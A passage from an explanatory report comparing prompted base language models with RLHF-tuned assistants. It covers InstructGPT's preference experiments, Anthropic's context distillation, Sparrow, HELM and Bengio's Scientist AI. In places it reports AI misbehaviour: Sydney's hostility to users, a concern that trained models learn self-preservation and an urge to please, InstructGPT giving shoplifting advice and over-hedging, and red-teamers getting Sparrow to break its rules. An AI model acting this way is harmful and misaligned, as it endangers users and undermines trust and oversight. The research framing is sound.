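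Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, was a possible test case. Its hostile behaviour towards users had attracted wide attention, and Branwen had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. Oliver called Sydney "economically unviable" and took it as evidence that supervised training was an inadequate substitute for RLHF. Another participant in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* blamed poor training data, noting that Sydney repeated itself in a way that text-davinci-002 did not. Because the account of Sydney's training was a guess, the case is weak evidence for either view.

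One commenter in the exchange suggested that supervised fine-tuning and RLHF differ only modestly in how well they produce good answers, but more in how well they prevent bad ones. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot may care most about its worst answers, particularly when hostile users try to provoke them. Average scores on ordinary test questions could therefore make a predictor look more competitive than it would be as a public product.

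Christiano also thought that RLHF was probably no more dangerous than imitation or conditioning for equally useful models, though he was uncertain and suspected that the differences were small. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a defender of conditioning objected that RLHF weakens the tie between a base model's outputs and what is likely in the real world. A respondent questioned whether a model that predicts human demonstrators lacks any important safety property of one that predicts internet text. The respondent added that people were free to use predictors of web text if that was a good way to get things done, but that it probably wasn't, and they would need a good reason to do it anyway.

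### Scientist AI

A more recent proposal, Scientist AI, is also meant to be a non-agentic predictor, but it does not aim to imitate human text. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe the design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It combines a world model, which generates theories to explain data, with another component that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the project, launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to develop such systems. LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

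Bengio's team warns that a model trained to continue human writing, which Hubinger and colleagues want to rely on, may also learn human drives such as self-preservation. RLHF, they add, may give the model an incentive to please people. On this view, a prompted base model would not be safe even if it were fully competitive.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that first turns most ordinary text into records of who claimed what. For example, "Red is the best color" becomes the fact that a particular person said so. The predictor then learns to explain these records, and whenever someone has asserted a claim about the world, one possible explanation must be that the claim is true. When a user asks a question, the predictor estimates the probability of an answer given all this evidence. Separate software withholds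 the answer if the predicted risk of harm from releasing it is too high.

Training never rewards the predictor for the effects its answers have on the world. The team calls this consequence invariance, and it rules out reinforcement learning towards preferred outcomes. Developers can record what happened after a prediction and include that record as ordinary data in a later training run, but they can't use it to choose between versions of the current model.

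According to the paper's main theorem, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error, before training favours some over others. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. The team argues that both quantities should be small but has not measured them for a working system.

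Bengio and colleagues state that competitive predictive performance depends on a separate argument about accuracy, which rests on two assumptions. The first is that factual explanations will prevail over imitation because one fact can explain many different statements. The second is that the distinction between a claim and a fact will carry over to subjects where the training data contain few directly established facts. Both assumptions need to be tested experimentally. The accuracy results also describe what happens as computation and data grow without limit, whereas a commercial product has to work with limited amounts of both.

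Implementation competitiveness is also harder to achieve for Scientist AI. Hubinger and colleagues could point to language models that companies had already trained, whereas Bengio's team needs a new way to prepare the data, and the 2026 paper gives requirements for that step without a finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". Even if that is true, the system could cost more to build and run than an assistant, or be less convenient to use.

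The proposal is also less demanding because the predictor doesn't always have to replace an agent. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that a non-agentic system could suggest hypotheses and design experiments for human scientists, help with research on safer AI, and check the actions of agents that other people build. In an example of such a check from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch, the predictor estimates what could go wrong, and other software compares the estimate with a safety limit before allowing the installation.

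For this job, the predictor has to judge actions accurately, quickly and cheaply enough that a company will run it alongside its agent. It does not have to match the agent at the agent's own work. But the company would pay for both systems, so it would need to value the extra safety or face a rule that required it. LawZero is now working on agentic extensions of the predictor, which its 2026 safety argument does not cover.

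## The InstructGPT preference experiments

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much people prefer a tuned model to a prompted one when both start from the same base. They tuned GPT-3 in several ways at each of three sizes (1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters) and paid people to compare the outputs. This comparison isolates the effects of tuning and prompting much better than sales do, because customers who switched to text-davinci-002 also got a newer base model.

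OpenAI had a stake in the outcome. It announced the results on the day it made instruction-tuned models its default, and its own staff designed the training, wrote the judging instructions and hired the judges. Ouyang and colleagues also did not release the code and data outsiders would need to repeat the main experiments.

### The prompts and the judges

Most of the prompts came from customers who had typed them into the Playground while trying the early instruct models. OpenAI had notified these customers that it might train on what they wrote. The team removed near-duplicates, took no more than about 200 prompts from any one customer, and did not use the same customer's prompts for both training and testing. More than 96% of the material was in English. In the set used to train the reward model, 45.6% of prompts were requests for a piece of writing, 12.4% were open questions and 11.2%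 were requests for ideas. Only 3.5% were classification tasks, which are common in academic tests.

The roughly 40 contractors who wrote the example answers also ranked outputs for training and did most of the final judging. OpenAI recruited them through Upwork and Scale AI and selected those who did well on a screening test. The test checked, among other things, whether they could recognise sensitive text and how often their rankings matched those of OpenAI's researchers. Of the 19 who answered a demographic survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American.

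OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks in the final tests. For borderline cases, it told them to ask which output they would rather receive from "a customer assistant who is trying to help you with this task".

Two contractors who compared the same outputs agreed on the better one 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time (margins here and below are 95% confidence intervals). Guessing would give 50%, so they shared a standard but applied it loosely. Most comparisons in the training data had a judgement from only one contractor. Much of that data also paired outputs from similar models, which probably made many of the choices close. This helps to explain how one model could beat another more than 73% of the time in the final tests.

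### The three training steps

Each step used its own set of prompts. The table gives the number in each training set and what people contributed.

| Step | Prompts from contractors | Prompts from customers | Human contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | An example answer to each prompt |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers to each prompt |
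| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | None |

In the supervised step, the team trained GPT-3 on the example answers for 16 passes through the data. After the first pass, the model got worse at predicting example answers it had not seen. But contractors preferred its outputs after more training, so the team continued training and used reward-model scores to choose a later version as the SFT model in the results.

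For the second step, the team trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters and used it for language models of all three sizes. A reward model with 175 billion parameters would have cost much more to use, and its training could be unstable. Training minimised this loss:

loss(θ) = −(1 / C(K, 2)) × E[ log σ( r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l) ) ]

x is a prompt, y_w is the answer the contractor preferred, and y_l is the other answer in the pair. r_θ(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, and θ stands for the model's parameters. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between two scores into a probability. E is the average over the contractors' comparisons. K is the number of answers ranked for a prompt, and C(K, 2) = K(K − 1) / 2 is the number of pairs they form, so nine answers give 36 pairs. Dividing by C(K, 2) keeps prompts with long rankings from dominating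 training.

If the reward model scores the preferred answer one point above the other, it gives that preference a probability of σ(1), or 73%, and the loss for the pair is 0.31. If it scores the preferred answer one point below, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Training therefore raises the scores of preferred answers and lowers those of the others, until the gap between two scores matches the log-odds that a contractor would prefer the higher-scoring answer.

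The third step used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the model can change at each update. The version that OpenAI called InstructGPT, or PPO-ptx in the technical results, maximised this objective:

objective(φ) = E[ r_θ(x, y) − β log( π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ log π_RL(x) ]

The parameters φ belong to the language model in training. π_RL(y | x) is the probability that this model gives to answer y after prompt x, and π_SFT(y | x) is the probability under the supervised model from which it started. The first average runs over customers' prompts and the model's answers to them. It rewards high scores and subtracts a penalty when the model makes an answer much more likely than the supervised model did. The team set β, the coefficient for the strength of this penalty, to 0.02.

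The last term uses text from GPT-3's original training data, so here x is ordinary text instead of a customer's prompt. It rewards the model for making that text probable, the same next-token prediction used to train the base model. Its weight, γ, was 27.8. The team also trained models with γ set to zero and called them PPO models.

The small value of β matters for the argument that RLHF is a form of conditioning. If the model were fully optimised without the last term, a β of 0.02 would mean that a reward difference of 0.1 points multiplies the odds between two answers by exp(0.1 / 0.02), or about 148. That difference corresponds to a predicted 52.5% chance that contractors choose the better answer. The model would therefore overwhelmingly favour answers that people barely prefer, and the supervised model's predictions would count for little. Actual training ended after 256,000 answers,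 presumably well short of that extreme. Contractors' ratings peaked with the penalty coefficient β around 0.01 to 0.02 and were poor at both 0 and 2.

### What the contractors preferred

Contractors most preferred the models trained with PPO, followed by the SFT model, GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, and plain GPT-3. The few-shot prompt was a fixed prefix that the team put before every request to get GPT-3 to follow instructions. Including the original training data in PPO training made little difference to contractors' preferences.

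The table gives InstructGPT's win rate against other versions of GPT-3, all with 175 billion parameters.

| Opponent | InstructGPT's win rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% |
| GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt | 71 ± 4% |
| SFT model | 73.4 ± 2% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79 ± 4% |

FLAN and T0 are large collections of academic language tasks, rewritten as instructions. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on about a million examples from each. Contractors rated the resulting models about the same as GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt, and below the SFT model, which was trained on about 13,000 demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues think the academic tasks were a poor match for what customers wanted. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customer requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

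Contractors preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of plain GPT-3, which was about 135 times larger at 175 billion parameters. Tuning therefore mattered more than size in this comparison. OpenAI reported that the preference held even when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt.

Contractors also recorded specific faults. They found that InstructGPT attempted the assigned task more often than GPT-3, more often kept to explicit limits such as "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less", and used language more suitable for a customer assistant. A customer would notice these differences at once, but they are mostly about control and manner and need not reflect any difference in the information stored in the two models.

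### How much of the gap the prompt closed

The win rates against plain and prompted GPT-3 allow a rough estimate of how much of tuning's benefit a prompt could supply. The estimate uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a single number for its strength. The log-odds that judges prefer A to B then equal A's strength minus B's:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = strength of A − strength of B

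where p is A's win rate over B. The reward model's loss makes the same assumption about individual answers.

InstructGPT won 85% of comparisons with plain GPT-3 and 71% of comparisons with GPT-3 given a few-shot prompt. If preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of these win rates measure the gap between the models, which was 1.73 without the prompt and 0.90 with it. The prompt therefore closed about 48% of the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT.

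This calculation is an illustration, not a result of the paper. Setting the two win rates at opposite ends of their confidence intervals gives estimates from 28% to 64%. The estimate also depends on the scale. In percentage points, InstructGPT's lead over an even split fell from 35 to 21, so the prompt closed 40% of the gap.

Other results from the experiment do not fit the Bradley–Terry assumption very well. InstructGPT beat the SFT model 73.4% of the time, while the FLAN and T0 models beat it only 29.8% and 26.8% of the time. Adding the log-odds predicts that InstructGPT should beat the FLAN model about 87% of the time and the T0 model about 88%, but the observed rates were 78% and 79%. Direct comparisons thus seem to understate large differences in strength. If that also applies to the 85% figure, the prompt may have closed somewhat more than half of the gap.

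A single hand-written prefix produced a substantial part of the improvement that tuning did. People could also understand the prefix, as the safety argument for predictors requires. But evaluators still preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the prompted base model by 71% to 29%. That would put the prompted model at a large disadvantage in any product that has to compete on the quality of its answers.

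### Facts, toxicity and test scores

Some tasks, such as summarising an article, call for answers that use only the information in the prompt. On these, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers and GPT-3 in 41%. These figures combine all three model sizes.

The results on TruthfulQA, 817 questions that tend to draw out common misconceptions, are less clear. When both models had a prompt with six sample questions and answers, an automatic grader rated 69% of InstructGPT's answers both true and informative, against 25% of GPT-3's. However, colleagues told the team that the automatic scores exaggerated the gains of the PPO models. By human evaluation, the improvement was "small but significant", and the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. The first version of the paper said InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers "about twice as often"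 as GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues changed this to "more often" in the conference version.

Tuning made the model follow instructions more closely, so its effect on toxicity depended on what people asked for. When asked to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, the advantage disappeared. When the team asked for maximally biased and offensive text, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3, with an average automatic toxicity score of 0.40 against 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1.

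InstructGPT showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias. These tests compare the probabilities that a model assigns to paired sentences, for example a sentence about a mechanic with "he" and the same sentence with "she". An unbiased model would assign both the same probability. Asking InstructGPT to be respectful made it favour one sentence of the pair more strongly, although not always the stereotyped one.

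InstructGPT still made simple mistakes. It tended to accept false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it answered that some experts believe doing so helps the brain. It could also hedge too much. Asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the hedging came partly from their instructions to contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims. The model also helped with harmful requests. When asked how to shoplift without getting caught, InstructGPT gave practical advice, while GPT-3 listed more questions, such as how to get away with murder.

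Tuning lowered scores on several standard tests, an effect OpenAI called the alignment tax. The table shows results for the 175-billion-parameter models. In SQuADv2 and DROP, the model answers questions about a passage, and DROP's questions often require counting or comparing numbers. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most sensible continuation of a text. Scores are out of 100, and higher is better.

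| Test | Prompt | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | InstructGPT (PPO-ptx) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | Zero-shot | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2 | Few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | Zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP | Few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | Zero-shot | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English | Few-shot | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
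| HellaSwag | Zero-shot | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag | Few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The PPO models lost the most, and mixing in the original training data recovered most of the losses. In a test on a small model, strengthening the penalty instead did not fully restore the scores, even with a β 100 times larger. InstructGPT scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, about the same on SQuADv2 when the prompt contained examples, and lower on translation and DROP. Supervised tuning also contributed to the losses, cutting the zero-shot DROP score from 27.5 to 15.8 on its own.

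Contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 by a wide margin, but GPT-3 was at least as capable on these tests of translation and answering questions about a document. A customer who mainly wanted translations or precise answers about a document could therefore have had a reason to keep using GPT-3 in early 2022. Preference ratings can differ from test results in this way when most of the judged tasks are open-ended writing.

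### What the tuning cost

OpenAI measured the computation used in each training run in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work done in one day by a machine that performs a million billion calculations per second. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Training the largest SFT model took 4.9, or 0.13% as much, and training the largest InstructGPT model took 60, or 1.6%. These figures exclude the contractors' pay. Ouyang and colleagues did not say how much that was, but described the cost of data collection as a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3.

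Tuning adds very little to the cost of training a base model, and an untuned model may be more expensive to run. For the kinds of requests in this experiment, contractors preferred a tuned model with fewer than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters to GPT-3 itself, and a smaller model needs far less computing for each token it writes.

The brief training also supports one of the premises behind the competitiveness claim. In its announcement, OpenAI suggested that tuning "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts alone. It reasoned that such a short run could teach the model little that was new. If so, nearly everything useful in InstructGPT was already in GPT-3, and prompts were a poor way to reach it, at least in 2022.

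### Whether the comparison was fair to GPT-3

The main test prompts came from users of instruct models, who naturally wrote plain instructions. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that this probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so they repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 itself. Those customers had often written the beginning of a document for the model to continue, such as a list headed "Baby name ideas for a boy" with the first two names filled in. The results did not change significantly, though the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse than before. This is good evidence that the preference for tuned models was not just due to how people phrased their requests.

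However, both sets of prompts came only from the Playground, a web page where people try things out, and not from finished applications. A company that had built a product on GPT-3 had more reason to spend days refining its prompt than someone experimenting in the Playground, so the experiment can't show how well GPT-3 performed for such companies.

The few-shot prefix had also received little work. Two of the paper's authors each spent an hour with GPT-3 and proposed two prefixes, and the one that earned GPT-3 the highest reward-model score on a separate set of prompts was chosen. That selection method gave GPT-3 some help that ordinary customers did not have. But the same prefix had to serve for every kind of request, while a customer with one task could have filled the prompt with examples of that task. The 71% figure therefore probably overstates InstructGPT's lead over a base model with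 a prompt carefully written for one task. It may be about right for someone who sends many different requests and does not want to write a new prompt for each.

The judges also hadn't written the prompts, so they had to guess what a customer wanted from the text alone. In one labelled test set, they marked the intent as unclear for 7.9% of prompts. If a customer wanted a strange or open-ended continuation, a contractor might have preferred the more orderly answer. The instruction to imagine a customer assistant could have had the same effect, because it meant judges compared the outputs against the kind of product OpenAI was training InstructGPT to be.

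There was also a risk that InstructGPT had merely learned the tastes of the 40 people who trained it. To check this, the team hired other contractors who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. These contractors preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original ones. The team also divided its regular contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of contractors in the same four groups 72.4% of the time and those of the remaining group 69.6%. The preference for InstructGPT was thus not peculiar to the people who trained it, but the new contractors came from the same two companies, so their agreement doesn't establish that OpenAI's customers would have made the same choices.

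Style may also have contributed to the win rates. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how models trained with RLHF tend to give longer answers with more formatting. OpenAI told its judges to mark down overly long or rambling answers, which should have limited the effect, but the published win rates do not distinguish preferences for content from preferences for style. This distinction may matter little to a seller, since customers can also prefer an answer for its style. It matters more for the competitiveness claim, because a prompt could in principle give a base model the same style.

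### How the supervised model fared

The experiment tested GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt, which is a pure predictor in the strict sense, and the SFT model, which is one in the broad sense because its training is still next-token prediction.

Contractors preferred the SFT model to GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt, so fine-tuning on demonstrations improved on prompting while still training the model to predict text. The size of the improvement is harder to tell. InstructGPT beat the SFT model 73.4% of the time and prompted GPT-3 71% of the time. If the SFT model had been much stronger than prompted GPT-3, InstructGPT should have beaten it less often than it beat prompted GPT-3. The two confidence intervals overlap, so the figures don't contradict the ranking, but they suggest that the difference was modest or that the preferences do not fit on a single scale.

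Both kinds of predictor lost clearly to the RLHF model. This is only weak evidence against the later remark by Paul Christiano, a co-author of the paper, that imitation learning worked nearly as well as RLHF, because the SFT model was not a strong representative of imitation learning. Only 11% of its training prompts came from customers, compared with 80% of the reward model's and all of those used for reinforcement learning. The test prompts also came from customers, so the RLHF model had trained on much more similar material. It also benefited from far more human judgements, because rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts produced at least 200,000 pairs of answers before the team discarded ties.

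The demonstrations also had weaknesses. Many of the contractors' 11,295 prompts repeated an instruction with different examples filled in, so the set contained fewer distinct tasks than prompts. The answers to these prompts averaged 38 tokens, compared with 88 for the answers to customers' prompts. A model that imitates such short answers is likely to be brief when a customer wants a full piece of writing. In the toxicity test, the SFT model was the least toxic but also the least preferred, and the team thought it might have been giving very short or broken responses.

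A fairer comparison would give the supervised model the same information about people's preferences, for example by fine-tuning it on the answers that contractors rated highest. That model would still be a predictor in the broad sense, but it would imitate better answers on more typical prompts. Ouyang and colleagues listed a version of this method as one that others could try, but did not include it in their comparison. This method closely resembles FeedME, which OpenAI used for the models it sold as InstructGPT for most of 2022. The published win rates therefore omit the kind of predictor that had the best commercial record.

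## Prompted base models against trained assistants in other tests

OpenAI's comparison gave GPT-3 a single fixed prefix for every kind of request. Tests with other models, longer prompts and outside testers help show how far the result applies to prompting in general. Anthropic and DeepMind tried more elaborate prompts on their own base models in 2021 and 2022, and two other groups compared models from many developers.

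### Anthropic's fourteen conversations

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic made the best early case for prompting. They wanted to see how far a prompt alone could make a base model helpful, honest and harmless. Two of them wrote 14 conversations, totaling 4,600 words, between a person and an invented assistant that was always polite, helpful and accurate. Given these conversations before a user's message, base models with up to 52 billion parameters replied as the assistant would.

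The two writers finished the prompt before the team built its tests, so they could not have tailored the prompt to those tests. The prompt still improved results on about 200 test items in which a model should favour the better of two replies. None of the prompt's 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing a harmful request, yet the prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour. Larger models wrote more toxic text than smaller ones without the prompt, but toxicity appeared to fall with model size when the prompt was used.

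The prompt did little harm to the larger models' abilities. On two tests of writing Python code, the prompt made small models worse but improved the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a test of completing passages, it lowered scores slightly at every size.

Contractors also made about 6,000 comparisons between pairs of models. Most of the models had the full prompt, but some had only one of the example conversations. At 52 billion parameters, the model with the short prompt won 47% of its comparisons with the fully prompted one. This suggests that a prompt an ordinary user could write in a few minutes might work nearly as well as a long one, at least in the contractors' judgment. But the contractors may have missed real differences. They preferred the largest model to one a quarter of its size only 55% of the time, which Askell and colleagues blamed on the contractors'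 lack of training and incentive to hurry.

Askell and colleagues did not measure a win rate for prompted models over unprompted ones. They left out unprompted models because these would rarely have kept to a conversation format. They also had no RLHF assistant to compare with.

### Training a prompt into the model

The 4,600-word prompt left only about 1,500 tokens free in the 8,192-token context window of Anthropic's models, and it would not have fit in GPT-3's 2,048-token window.

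Askell and colleagues introduced context distillation to free that room and save the cost of processing the prompt with every request. The method trains a model to make the same predictions without the prompt as the original model makes with it. Training minimises this loss:

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

C is the prompt and X is other text that might follow it. p₀ is the original model, and p_θ is the model in training, with parameters θ. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical.

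Context distillation aims to make a model behave as though the prompt were already in its context, which differs from fine-tuning the model on the prompt itself. Suppose the prompt is the list of numbers from 1 to 63. A base model given this list will predict 64 next, and a context-distilled model should do the same without being given the list. Fine-tuning on the list teaches a model that such lists are common, but doesn't teach it to begin a new text with 64.

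For its assistant, the team placed the 14 conversations before samples of other text, half from the original training data and half from questions and answers on the website Stack Exchange. At each position in the text, the team recorded the prompted 52-billion-parameter model's 50 most likely next tokens and their probabilities. It then trained models without the prompt to reproduce those probabilities, with all other tokens grouped as a 51st option. Contractors slightly preferred the prompted models, and the models trained without the prompt won 46% of comparisons at the same size.

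The distilled model is still a pure predictor in the broad sense, since its only task is to predict tokens. Because it is trained to match the prompted model's predictions, it is also about as close as training can come to what Hubinger and colleagues call a conditional of the base model. A company willing to do some training could use the method to sell a prompted predictor without asking customers to write the prompt or pay for processing it. Predictors therefore need not be inconvenient or require long prompts, though their answers may not be good enough.

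Askell and colleagues expected prompting to have significant limits. A prompt might only lead a model to imitate some mixture of its training text, so the model would do no better than the people who wrote that text. A model that imitates an honest human assistant may also misrepresent its own abilities, for example by implying that it can book a flight as the human could. And a prompt written for a pure predictor might no longer work if developers trained later models with several methods, including reinforcement learning.

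Their other experiments gave them a further reason to look beyond imitation. When answers varied in quality by degrees, as summaries do, models trained to rank answers were much better at recognising good ones than models trained to imitate them. When answers either passed or failed, as code does, there was little difference. The experiments tested only how well models judge answers, but the team thought that reinforcement learning based on such rankings could bring similar gains in writing them.

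### RLHF against the distilled prompt

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested that expectation at Anthropic. They trained the distilled model further with RLHF and compared the versions before and after in preference tests. Unlike OpenAI, they did not first fine-tune on answers written by contractors, so the comparison isolates the effect of RLHF.

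In open-ended conversations, crowdworkers saw one reply from each of two models at every turn and chose the better one. The team converted these choices into Elo scores, which are Bradley–Terry strengths on the scale used in chess, where every 400 points of lead multiplies the odds of winning by 10. A model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of comparisons, rising to 76% at 200 points and 85% at 300. InstructGPT's 71% win rate over prompted GPT-3 would be a lead of about 156 points.

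Crowdworkers clearly preferred the final RLHF models to the distilled ones. Bai and colleagues plotted the scores against model size, and the lines for the two kinds of model were roughly parallel, so RLHF added about the same number of points at each size.

Another of their tests gives a rough measure of the gain. The distilled model wrote several answers to each message, and a preference model, Anthropic's name for a reward model, picked the one to show. Crowdworkers liked the results more as the number of answers rose from 1 to 4, 16 and 64. The team roughly estimated that the final RLHF models did about as well as the distilled model did with 64 answers, or better.

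The distilled predictor could therefore produce answers of nearly the same quality, but only occasionally. By Leike's measure, writing 64 answers instead of one takes 6,300% more computing per reply, not counting the scoring. The method also needs a preference model, so a company that uses it has already paid for human feedback and avoids only the reinforcement learning run.

This result also bears on whether RLHF is a form of conditioning. Generating many answers from a model and keeping only those that meet a standard directly conditions the model on meeting it. Bai and colleagues found that, for much of training, the reward rose roughly with the square root of the divergence between the trained model and its starting point. They conjectured that RLHF might change the model much as this kind of selection does, by concentrating on behaviour it already had, but the pattern alone doesn't rule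 out that the model was learning something new.

The shared starting point makes this a cleaner test of RLHF than OpenAI's, but the sampling settings may have favoured the RLHF models. The team had previously used top-p sampling, which stops a model from choosing very unlikely tokens, but turned it off for all models because the RLHF models did better without it. They thought this was the main reason the distilled models' scores were closer together than the prompted models' had been in 2021. The distilled model might have done better with top-p sampling.

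The judges agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, and they often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. They also preferred one RLHF model's answers to those of hired professional writers 56% of the time. Bai and colleagues warned against reading much into that result, partly because many of the questions were easy. The result still suggests that the judges' preferences reflected the impression an answer made as well as its usefulness.

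Prompting did better in one test, where models with extra training on Python completed functions from short descriptions. A model prompted with example conversations, including a couple about code, solved slightly more problems than the same model after RLHF. The human feedback contained very little code, so a few relevant examples helped more on this task than a large amount of general feedback. The team nevertheless concluded that there was "little reason to deploy models that have not been finetuned for alignment". Their results support that for a general assistant, but a company with a single narrow task might reasonably have chosen the prompt.

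### Sparrow against prompted Chinchilla

DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, built an assistant called Sparrow from Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion parameters. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) compared the two models on human preferences and rule-breaking.

For the prompted version of Chinchilla, the team wrote an example of good conversation and revised it as they saw how the model behaved. A second prompt showed the model how to write a Google search and use the result as evidence. To make Sparrow, the team first fine-tuned Chinchilla on replies that raters had preferred and on conversations that broke none of its 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice." They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for replies that raters preferred and for following the rules. For each message,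 Sparrow wrote eight replies, four of them with search results, and reward models picked the best.

In the preference test, raters chose among three replies, one from the model under test and two from prompted Chinchilla, which always searched in one version and never in the other. The team used both versions to keep raters from favouring or rejecting a reply just because it came with evidence. A model no better than the two baselines would win about a third of the time, so a model can score below 50% and still do better than the baselines.

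In the other test, which was adversarial, raters received one of 18 rules and tried to talk the model into breaking it. They succeeded against Sparrow in 8% of conversations. Prompted Chinchilla did much worse on most of the rules, but Sparrow's training did not help with the rules against stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical or legal advice. The team had collected less data on these rules, partly to protect raters from upsetting material, and Sparrow often found convincing search results to support medical claims.

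Sparrow had the best combination of high rater preference and low rule-breaking, but part of its advantage came from choosing among several replies, which also made raters like prompted Chinchilla more. Glaese and colleagues gave exact figures for a narrower measure, which was how often raters found replies with search evidence both plausible and supported by that evidence.

| Model | Without choosing among eight replies | Best of eight replies |
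|---|---|---|
| Prompted Chinchilla | 70% | 71% |
| Chinchilla with supervised fine-tuning | 57% | 76% |
| Chinchilla with reinforcement learning | 68% (best of two) | 78% |

The 70% figure somewhat overstates how well prompted Chinchilla did, because that version gave evidence in only 70% of the cases where raters thought it was needed. The other versions did so at least 84% of the time. With eight replies each, reinforcement learning led prompting by 7 percentage points.

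The supervised model in the table is close to the kind of predictor that OpenAI left out of its published comparison, because it learned from model outputs that people had rated highly. When reward models chose among eight of its replies, it came within 2 points of the reinforcement learning model, which is inside the margin of error. However, the reward models were not predictors of text, and Sparrow still did better overall on preference and rule-breaking. The result modestly supports Christiano's view that imitation can come close to RLHF.

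The gap was wider in a smaller test, in which some of the researchers checked facts in 100 conversations with each model. They rated 63% of Sparrow's replies as fully true, compared with 44% of prompted Chinchilla's. The prompted model could not search Google in this test, so the difference reflects search access as well as training.

Sparrow's low rate of rule-breaking depended on training specifically against rule-breaking. When DeepMind used reinforcement learning to reward only replies that people preferred, raters liked the model much more but could also get it to break rules more often. Bai and colleagues had similarly found that their models trained only for helpfulness were far easier to push into harmful answers. DeepMind also tested Sparrow on rules it had used in training, so the 8% rate may not carry over to problems that nobody had written a rule for.

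### HELM and the value of size

Anthropic and DeepMind each tested only their own models. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), a Stanford project known as HELM, tested 30 models from 12 organisations. The tests covered 16 core sets of problems, including question answering, summarisation and classification. Every model received the same prompts, normally with five worked examples.

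The most accurate model was text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned with FeedME. TNLG v2, an untuned model from Microsoft and NVIDIA with 530 billion parameters, came second. An Anthropic model tuned with human feedback came third. It had 52 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as TNLG v2, and matched it on most tasks. Liang and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning has broad advantages.

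The larger untuned model did better on tasks that depended on recalling facts. When the models had to answer Natural Questions without documents, TNLG v2 scored 38.5% and the Anthropic model 28.7%. On WikiFact, another test of factual knowledge, the scores were 34.3% and 22.3%. Tuning did not make up for size on every task, and a customer who mainly needed factual recall could have had reason to choose the untuned model.

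HELM used the same prompts for every model, but the developers had used different training data and amounts of computing power, so the ranking cannot isolate the effect of tuning. Text-davinci-002, for example, had the advantage of a strong base model, code-davinci-002, which scored higher than it did on school mathematics problems (52.1% to 35.0%).

Using the same prompts for every model is also not entirely neutral. OPT, an untuned model with 175 billion parameters, scored 79.1% on HellaSwag when each possible answer appeared in a separate prompt. When the options appeared together, as in a multiple-choice exam, it scored 30.2%, barely better than guessing. Liang and colleagues chose simple, generic prompts to encourage models that work without special wording. Their scores therefore reflect both how capable a model is and how easy it is to prompt, and a base model with a low score might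 have done well in another format. On the other hand, the prompts included five worked examples, which is more help than most people give a chatbot.
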